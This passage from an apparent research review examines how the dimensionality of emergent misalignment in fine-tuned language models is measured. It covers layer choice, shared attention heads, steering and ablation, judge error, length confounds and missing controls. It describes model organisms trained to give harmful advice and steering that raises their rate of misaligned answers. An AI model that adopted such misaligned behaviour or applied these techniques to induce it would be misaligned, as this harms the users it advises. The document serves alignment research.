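Layer 23 had the largest gap for the medical and financial organisms. For sports, layer 35 was ahead by 0.0001, effectively a tie. The sports organism also had a flatter profile, with 90% of its maximum gap at layer 27, while the other two had less than half of theirs. Haseeb and Tahir used layer 23 for all three.

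Steering at this layer confirmed that it affects behaviour, increasing the number of misaligned answers from 12 to 17 of 20 for the medical model, from 7 to 10 of 20 for the financial model and from 30 to 48 of 80 for the sports model. A large gap shows where the direction is easy to detect, but the researchers acknowledge that misalignment may arise in an earlier layer. The gaps are also small, since a change of 0.08 in a cosine moves the activation only slightly towards the direction.

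The studies of cosines between organisms also used different layers. Nadaf measured 24 layers, Li and colleagues measured every layer, and Drake and Eberstadt used a band of late layers, chosen because movement along their misalignment direction was concentrated there. High cosines seem to be stable across layers. The medical–financial cosine in Olmo stayed between 0.73 and 0.82. Intermediate cosines vary more. The cosine between medical advice and the same advice given as code ranged from 0.36 to 0.63, which corresponds to an effective dimension from 1.8 to 1.4.

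### Shared attention heads

If organisms share a direction, they may also share the parts of the network that write it. Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared parts among the 368 attention heads before layer 23. For each organism, they ran the original model, replaced one head's output with the same head's output in the organism, and measured how much the residual stream at layer 23 moved towards the misalignment direction.

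Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five for every organism. All the top-ranked heads lie in layers 17 to 22, which contain 96 heads. Three random sets of five from those 96 would share only 0.014 heads on average, so the overlap is very unlikely to be chance. It is less surprising given that the organisms started from the same weights, were trained on similar data and were run on the same text.

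Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the heads matter for free-form answers by replacing the outputs of each organism's top five heads with those of the original model. They measured misalignment on 144 answers per condition, using the stricter coherence floor of 70 described earlier.

| Organism | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
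| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. The medical organism kept more than half of its misalignment, so other components must also contribute to it, and the heads shared across organisms do not contribute equally in each.

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. On fixed answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the heads' outputs in one organism with those from another and measured how much of the heads' original effect this restored, relative to using the original model's outputs. The average effect restored ranged from 59% (medical outputs in the financial organism) to 119% (sports outputs in the medical organism).

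Organisms that share heads may also share a direction, but they need not. A head can write along many directions, depending on the tokens it reads, so two organisms could use the same head to write different things. Different heads could also write the same direction. The interchangeability is better evidence of a common direction than the overlap in location, though it rests on nine prompts. All three organisms learned from advice, so an insecure-code organism would be a more demanding test, especially given the low cosines that Li and colleagues found.

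### What choosing the best layer does to a count

Researchers usually report the layer where their method works best. This makes sense for finding an effective intervention, but it affects the count of dimensions.

Reporting the removal count at the best layer selects the layer where misalignment is most concentrated. A change that occupies one dimension where an adapter writes it can occupy three a layer later, as in the earlier example with two neurons. A count of one at the best layer means that misalignment passes through a single direction at that layer, but it may occupy more dimensions at other layers, and a monitor there might need to track more directions.

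Choosing the best layer also makes lucky results more likely. Suppose ablating one direction is not enough at any layer, but a small sample of answers gives a 5% chance at each layer that it will appear to be. If the results at 36 layers were independent, the chance of at least one apparent success would be 84%. Results at neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so the true chance is lower, but the bias is always towards a smaller count. Haseeb and Tahir limited this bias by using separate prompts to choose the layer, rank the heads and test the replacements.

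The best layer for one purpose may not be the best for another. Joad and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B at layer 16 but took the direction for ablation from layer 12, at a different token. Li and colleagues analysed the same insecure-code organism, built on Gemma-3-27B, at layer 39 to measure distance from the training data and at layer 20 to test small changes to the prompt. A sufficiency count from one layer and a removal count from another describe different vectors, so comparing them gives little evidence about whether a single direction works for both steering and ablation.

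The choice of layer also affects comparisons between organisms. Using each organism's best layer would move the sports organism in Haseeb and Tahir's scan to layer 35 and leave the other two at 23. The directions could then have a low cosine even if the organisms used the same mechanism, because later layers transform what earlier ones write. Using a common layer avoids this but may suit some organisms better than others.

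Ablating at several layers also makes the count ambiguous. Nadaf's four-dimensional subspace had a separate version at each of three layers, so the intervention removed up to 12 directions, though the paper describes its rank as four. Ablating a separate mean-difference direction at each of 48 layers could likewise involve 48 directions but be counted as one. The count per layer is a reasonable measure of how concentrated misalignment is at one point in the network, but the total across layers is closer to what a developer would have to monitor or remove.

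## Measurement error in the estimates

Even with the organism and the layers fixed, a count of dimensions can be no more accurate than the misalignment rates used to compute it. The removal count depends most directly on these rates, because the search stops when the rate reaches a floor, usually the rate of the original model or of a benign fine-tune. An error of one or two percentage points matters little when the rate is 20%, but near the floor it can add or remove a round of the search.

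### How sample size changes the count

In an invented example, a benign fine-tune gives misaligned answers 1.0% of the time. An organism's true misalignment rate is 20%, and it falls to 6%, 3%, 1.6% and 1.0% as a researcher ablates one, two, three and four directions. The researcher stops at the first rate that lies within two standard errors of the benign rate. If the two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each come from *n* answers, the standard error of their difference is

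√((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*).

For rates of 3% and 1%, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 percentage points with 200 answers per rate and 0.7 with 800, so only the larger sample is enough to detect the 2-point gap. The table assumes that the measured rates equal the true ones.

| Directions ablated | True rate | Detectably above 1.0% with 200 answers? | With 800? | With 5,000? |
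|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 3% | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1.6% | no | no | yes |
| 4 | 1.0% | no | no | no |

The same model organism has a removal count of two, three or four, depending on how many answers the researcher collects. Small samples end the search early, which biases the estimated number of dimensions downward.

### What zero misaligned answers can show

The true rate of misaligned answers can be above zero even when the measured rate is 0%. If the true rate is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no misaligned answer among *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

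Nadaf found no misaligned answers among 2,100 after ablating the persona subspace throughout training, so the upper bound on the misalignment rate is 0.14% if the answers are independent. But they came from only 83 questions. Across three seeds, each of the eight standard questions had 150 answers and each of the other 75 had 12. Answers to the same question tend to resemble one another, and if they were perfectly correlated, there would be only 83 independent observations and the bound would be 3.6%.

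The effective sample size lies between the number of questions and the number of answers. With *n* answers in total, *m* per question, and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same question, it is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). Spreading the 2,100 answers evenly gives about 25 per question, and a correlation of 0.2 would then reduce them to about 360 effective answers, for an upper bound of 0.8%. Many studies use only the eight standard questions. If answers to the same question were perfectly correlated, a rate of zero on those eight would leave an upper bound of 31%, however many answers the researcher sampled.

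Excluding answers shrinks the sample further. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, a coding model in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments answered most questions with code and gave only 38 coherent prose answers. None was misaligned, but the 95% upper bound on the misalignment rate is 7.9%, well above the 3.4% that LoRA produced in the general-purpose 32B model. When prompted to reason step by step, the coding model gave 114 coherent prose answers, two of them misaligned, and the upper bound was still about 5.5%.

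### Scores and thresholds

Nadaf's judge gives coarse scores, so the measured misalignment rate depends heavily on the cutoff. In the unablated organism, every alignment score was a multiple of five, and more than four fifths of the answers scored either 20 or 30. Only answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned. If a score of 30 also counted, the rate would be more than 80% before any exclusions, compared with the published 27.7%.

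An ablation that moves most answers from 20 to 30 would therefore seem to remove almost all the misalignment, although the judge still rates the answers as badly misaligned. The average alignment score has no threshold, so it is a useful check. In Nadaf's experiment, the average rose from 34 to about 93 when the subspace was absent during training, so the threshold does not explain the result.

The measured misalignment rate also depends on whether answers on the subject of the fine-tuning are included. Reckless financial advice from a model trained to give it is narrow misbehaviour, and Nadaf excludes it. In one pair of models, this exclusion lowered the misalignment rates from 33.7% and 33.3% to 22.6% and 20.9%. A researcher who includes such answers may successfully ablate the broad misalignment, then search for another direction to explain the narrow advice that remains.

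A judge can also make plain mistakes. If it misses a share *m* of the misaligned answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the aligned ones, a true rate of *p* becomes a measured rate of

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If the judge misses 10% of misaligned answers (*m*) and wrongly flags 2% of aligned ones (*f*), a model that is never misaligned has a measured rate of 2%. A search that stops only when the measured rate reaches zero would therefore never end. Comparing the organism with a benign fine-tune scored by the same judge cancels the constant part of the error, but shrinks every difference between models by 12%. The comparison fails if *f* depends on the model's style. Gupta and colleagues found with benign but odd fine-tunes that unusual content can raise the rate by several points. If an organism keeps an odd tone after the ablation, the search may remove the tone in later rounds,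 and the estimate would then include it as misalignment.

Checks on judges have given mixed results. Drake and Eberstadt compared their judge with GPT-4o on 678 answers, and the two agreed on whether an answer was misaligned 97.8% of the time. Such agreement can be high simply because most answers are aligned, but the two judges' alignment scores also had a correlation of 0.976. Li and colleagues scored answers for evilness from 0 to 100 and found a rank correlation of only 0.60 between their judge and human ratings of 200 answers. They consider this reliable enough, and it may be for averages over many answers, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether a rate is 1% or 2%.

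Some errors can produce a false misalignment rate of zero. One common method computes each score as a probability-weighted average over the numbers the judge might write next, which works only if each number is a single token. Nadaf's judge writes one digit at a time, so this method would have turned a coherence score of 85 into 8. Every answer would have failed the coherence condition, and every misalignment rate would have been 0% with no error message. Nadaf found the problem before scoring and used a different method.

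### When damage passes for removal

The misalignment rate over all answers is the share of answers that are coherent multiplied by the misalignment rate among coherent answers. If 95% of a model organism's answers are coherent and 20% of those are misaligned, the overall rate is 19%. Suppose an ablation then damages the model so that only 40% of its answers are coherent, with 20% of those still misaligned. The overall rate falls to 8%, so the ablation appears to have removed more than half of the misalignment, although the rate among coherent answers has not changed.

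Nadaf's steering experiment had a similar problem, because the usual misalignment rate there also divides by all answers, including incoherent ones. At the strongest dose that left the text fluent, 98.1% of answers were coherent and the misalignment rate was 45.4%. At the next dose, only 4.7% were coherent and the rate fell to 5.4%. But 87.4% of the coherent answers were misaligned, so the steering was still producing misalignment.

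Dividing by the number of coherent answers corrects for damage that affects all answers equally, but not for damage that falls mainly on misaligned answers, for instance because they are less typical of what the model writes. It can also leave very few answers to count. The safest practice is to report both rates with the share of coherent answers, and to compare the ablation with a control that reduces coherence by the same amount. Drake and Eberstadt's reduction to 9.8% meets this standard because they measured it at matched coherence, but their lower figure of 3.1%, from ablation at every layer, does not.

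### Log-probability margins

The log-probability margin avoids both the judge's thresholds and the randomness of sampling. For each question *q*, the researcher fixes a misaligned answer *a*⁺ and an aligned answer *a*⁻ and computes

log *p*(*a*⁺ | *q*) − log *p*(*a*⁻ | *q*),

then averages over all the pairs. Nadaf used 195 pairs for 75 questions. Both answers in each pair came from the same pool of organism answers, so that the margin would not measure the difference between an organism's writing style and the original model's. They also had similar lengths, because each log-probability is a sum over tokens and a longer answer normally has a lower total.

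The margin can change substantially while the judged rate of misaligned answers stays at zero. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, and its average margin was −79 nats. If that margin rose by 50 nats, the aligned answer in an average pair would still be trillions of times more likely than the misaligned one. A search that stops when the margin returns to its original value could therefore find more directions than one that stops when the judged rate reaches the floor.

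But the margin does not measure whether the model would write either answer, and it can change for reasons unrelated to misalignment. In Nadaf's four-subject experiment, the benign mixture produced a judged misalignment rate of only 1.0%, yet it raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers almost as much as the harmful mixture did. Every fine-tune in that experiment also raised the log-probability of the *aligned* answers, by 62 to 84 nats, and Nadaf has not identified why.

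The same weakness appeared at the start of training. Nadaf computed how much the first optimiser step would raise the margin. In 69% of question groups, a step on insecure code would raise it more than a step on the educational version. This is the expected order, although the judged rates did not show it. However, a step on ordinary chat data would raise the margin more than a step on insecure code.

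A fixed set of answers also covers only some kinds of misalignment, so an ablation could lower the margin by suppressing those answers while the model still misbehaves in other ways. The judged rate is based on whatever the model writes, but it is too coarse to detect small changes. Using a margin to locate a change and judged answers to confirm it would compensate for some of these weaknesses.

### Response length and apparent realignment

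Training data can also mislead researchers. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then good advice, then risky advice again, and also in the opposite order. At first, misalignment seemed easy to undo. About 40 examples of good advice greatly reduced the misalignment rate, and the model then stayed aligned through a second round of risky training.

The researchers had generated the good answers with GPT-4o, and these were much longer than the risky ones. When they shortened the good answers to a similar length and repeated the experiment, they could misalign the realigned model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. They conclude that the apparent rapid realignment was largely an artefact of response length, although the results they describe give clearer evidence that the lasting resistance to misalignment disappeared than they do about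 the speed of the first recovery.

The experiment does not show why length mattered. Longer answers contain more training tokens, so each good example may have changed the model more. The model may instead have learned to write long answers in general, and its long answers may have happened to be more careful.

Nadaf objects that the length difference was in the good answers made for this experiment, not in the datasets that other studies use to create model organisms, and that matching the lengths removed the apparent immunity but not the misalignment. The objection is fair. The result still shows that a property of the text unrelated to harm can greatly change the measured misalignment rate, though it doesn't show that emergent misalignment itself is an artefact. Rao and colleagues used only one model and report no repeated training runs.

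### What an artefact does to a direction

If misaligned answers are systematically shorter than aligned ones, the mean-difference direction between them will partly encode length. Averaging over tokens does not prevent this, because activations early in an answer differ from those later on.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the first coordinate of the residual stream encodes misalignment and the second encodes brevity. Misaligned answers average (1, 2) and aligned answers average (0, 0), so the mean-difference direction is (0.447, 0.894). Ablating this direction moves a typical misaligned answer from (1, 2) to (0, 0), which looks like complete removal. But on a question that calls for a longer answer, a misaligned answer at (1, 0) moves to (0.8, −0.4) and keeps 80% of its activation along the misalignment coordinate. If the model still misbehaves on such questions, the next round finds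 a second direction, (0.894, −0.447), and the removal count is two, although misalignment occupies one coordinate.

The same artefact makes the count too low when a researcher compares organisms. Suppose two organisms encode misalignment along perpendicular coordinates and brevity along a shared third coordinate. If their mean differences are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), the cosine similarity of their directions is 0.8, which gives an effective dimension of 1.2 instead of 2. Short misaligned answers alone could produce the level of similarity used to support the convergence claim. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the cosine similarities cannot rule it out.

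Researchers can avoid this length confound by matching the lengths of the misaligned and aligned answers, or by having the model read identical answers under different system prompts, as Nadaf did. Drake and Eberstadt compared answer lengths between models, not between the misaligned and aligned answers that define a direction. Coherent prose answers averaged about 95 words after full fine-tuning on insecure code, 111 after LoRA on insecure code and 126 after full fine-tuning on secure code, so length did not track the misalignment rate.

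### Random controls

A random control for steering should be a vector with the same norm as the steering vector, since a longer vector disturbs the model more. Norm doesn't matter for ablation, which depends only on the directions removed, so the usual control is a random subspace of the same rank.

Ablating a random subspace of the same rank as the misalignment subspace does not disturb the activations by the same amount. If a four-dimensional misalignment subspace contained 5% of an activation's squared length, a random subspace of a 5,120-dimensional residual stream would need about 256 dimensions to remove as much. A control drawn from the leading principal components of the activations would match the rank and come closer to matching the share of squared length removed. Nadaf's random ablation matched only the rank. It used a single random subspace, so its confidence interval does not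 include variation between random subspaces.

A direction that represents an unrelated concept is a stricter control than a random one. Drake and Eberstadt steered their transplant recipient with a sentiment direction of the same length as the misalignment direction. The misalignment rate was 0.38%, compared with 3.55% for the misalignment direction, 0.90% for a random direction and 0.55% without steering. So not every direction the model uses for a concept has the same effect as the misalignment direction.

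### Benign fine-tunes, seeds and questions

The table compares the controls in the four studies that bear most directly on how reliable the counts are.

| Study | Random control | Benign fine-tune | Repeated training | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | matched for rank (ablation) or norm (steering) | good medical advice and a four-subject mixture | three seeds for ablation during training | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
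| Drake and Eberstadt | matched for norm, plus a sentiment direction | secure code and good medical advice, but none for finance or sport | four or five seeds for LoRA against full fine-tuning, three for steering, one for ablation and the rank ladder | mainly Qwen2.5, 7B to 32B |
| Li and colleagues | none for the ablation | none for the ablation | one organism for the ablation | six from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, one for the ablation |
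| Rao and colleagues | none | good financial advice, as a training phase | none reported | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |

Other studies include some of the missing controls. Haseeb and Tahir replaced random attention heads as a control and used separate prompts for choosing components and testing them, but only in one small Qwen model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu, who mainly studied a Llama model, blocked random features as a control and evaluated their models on held-out questions. Gulati and Raval counted dimensions by variance but had no benign spectrum for comparison.

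Most of the ablation evidence comes from Qwen2.5 and may not carry over to other model families. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B on insecure code, the share of insecure code it wrote was about 21%, compared with 10% for the control. Its misalignment rate was only 1.7%, compared with 0.5% for the control, and the difference was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

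Repeated training matters because a confidence interval computed from one model's answers does not include variation between training runs. The misalignment rates of Drake and Eberstadt's three unsteered medical organisms had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, whereas sampling 800 answers would alone produce about 1.5. Their code directions also agreed less closely between training runs than the high split-half reliability would suggest, so a direction estimated precisely for one organism can describe other organisms trained on the same data less well.

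An effect measured in a single run can also fail to replicate. In their first run, full fine-tuning on insecure code moved the model further from the misalignment direction than secure code did, by 0.05 in cosine similarity. Across four runs, the average gap was 0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.032. Dropping runs also introduces bias. Drake and Eberstadt's transplant average leaves out the run that produced too few misaligned answers to estimate a direction (one in 251 coherent prose answers), so the average describes only runs that became misaligned.

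The choice of questions adds error that sampling more answers cannot reduce. Three of the eight standard questions never produced a misaligned answer in Nadaf's code fine-tunes, and one question dominated the results of every model. Small changes in wording also affect the results. Li and colleagues appended random tokens to the eight questions and sampled 30 answers to each altered version. In four model organisms, the average evilness score differed across versions of the same question by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. These figures are the spread over many versions, so the typical difference between two versions would be smaller. A direction estimated from the eight questions and tested on the same wording may therefore succeed partly because of that wording.

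Held-out questions test for this only if they differ from the original questions in more than phrasing. Li and colleagues also used the projection onto a misalignment direction to predict which altered versions of a model would give more harmful answers. The rank correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.69 across three model organisms, so in some of them the direction missed much of what determined the model's behaviour.

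### Which results bound a count

If ablating *k* directions lowers the misalignment rate to the floor without damaging the model, the removal count is at most *k* for that organism and those layers. Errors that add unnecessary rounds, such as a poorly estimated direction or a judge that penalises tone, leave this upper bound valid but loose. Too few answers can make it false, as in the first example, where the researcher with 200 answers would have reported an upper bound of two for an organism that needs four. It is safer to report that ablating *k* directions brings the rate below a stated level, such as the upper end of its confidence interval.

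A lower bound is much harder to establish. If misalignment remains after one direction is ablated, that direction was not enough, but another might have been. Drake and Eberstadt's remainder of 3.1% therefore does not show that their organism needs two directions. To show that, they would have to search over single directions and find that none works, with enough answers to detect one that does. Winninger's tests of refusal in Qwen3-8B come closer, because no method worked well with one direction and one method worked much better with three. They still do not prove that refusal needs more than one direction, because a search can miss a direction that works. No published result appears to rule out a removal count of one for an ordinary organism with emergent misalignment.

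One successful run at rank 1 shows that the installation rank is 1, the lowest possible rank. A failure at low rank gives a lower bound only for the training recipe used, because a run with a different learning rate or more data might succeed.

Several other results give neither an upper nor a lower bound on the removal count. Successful steering with one vector is compatible with any number of directions, and so is a variance count. Li and colleagues found that ablating another organism's direction raised misalignment, which shows that the direction was the wrong one to ablate but does not constrain how many directions must be removed.
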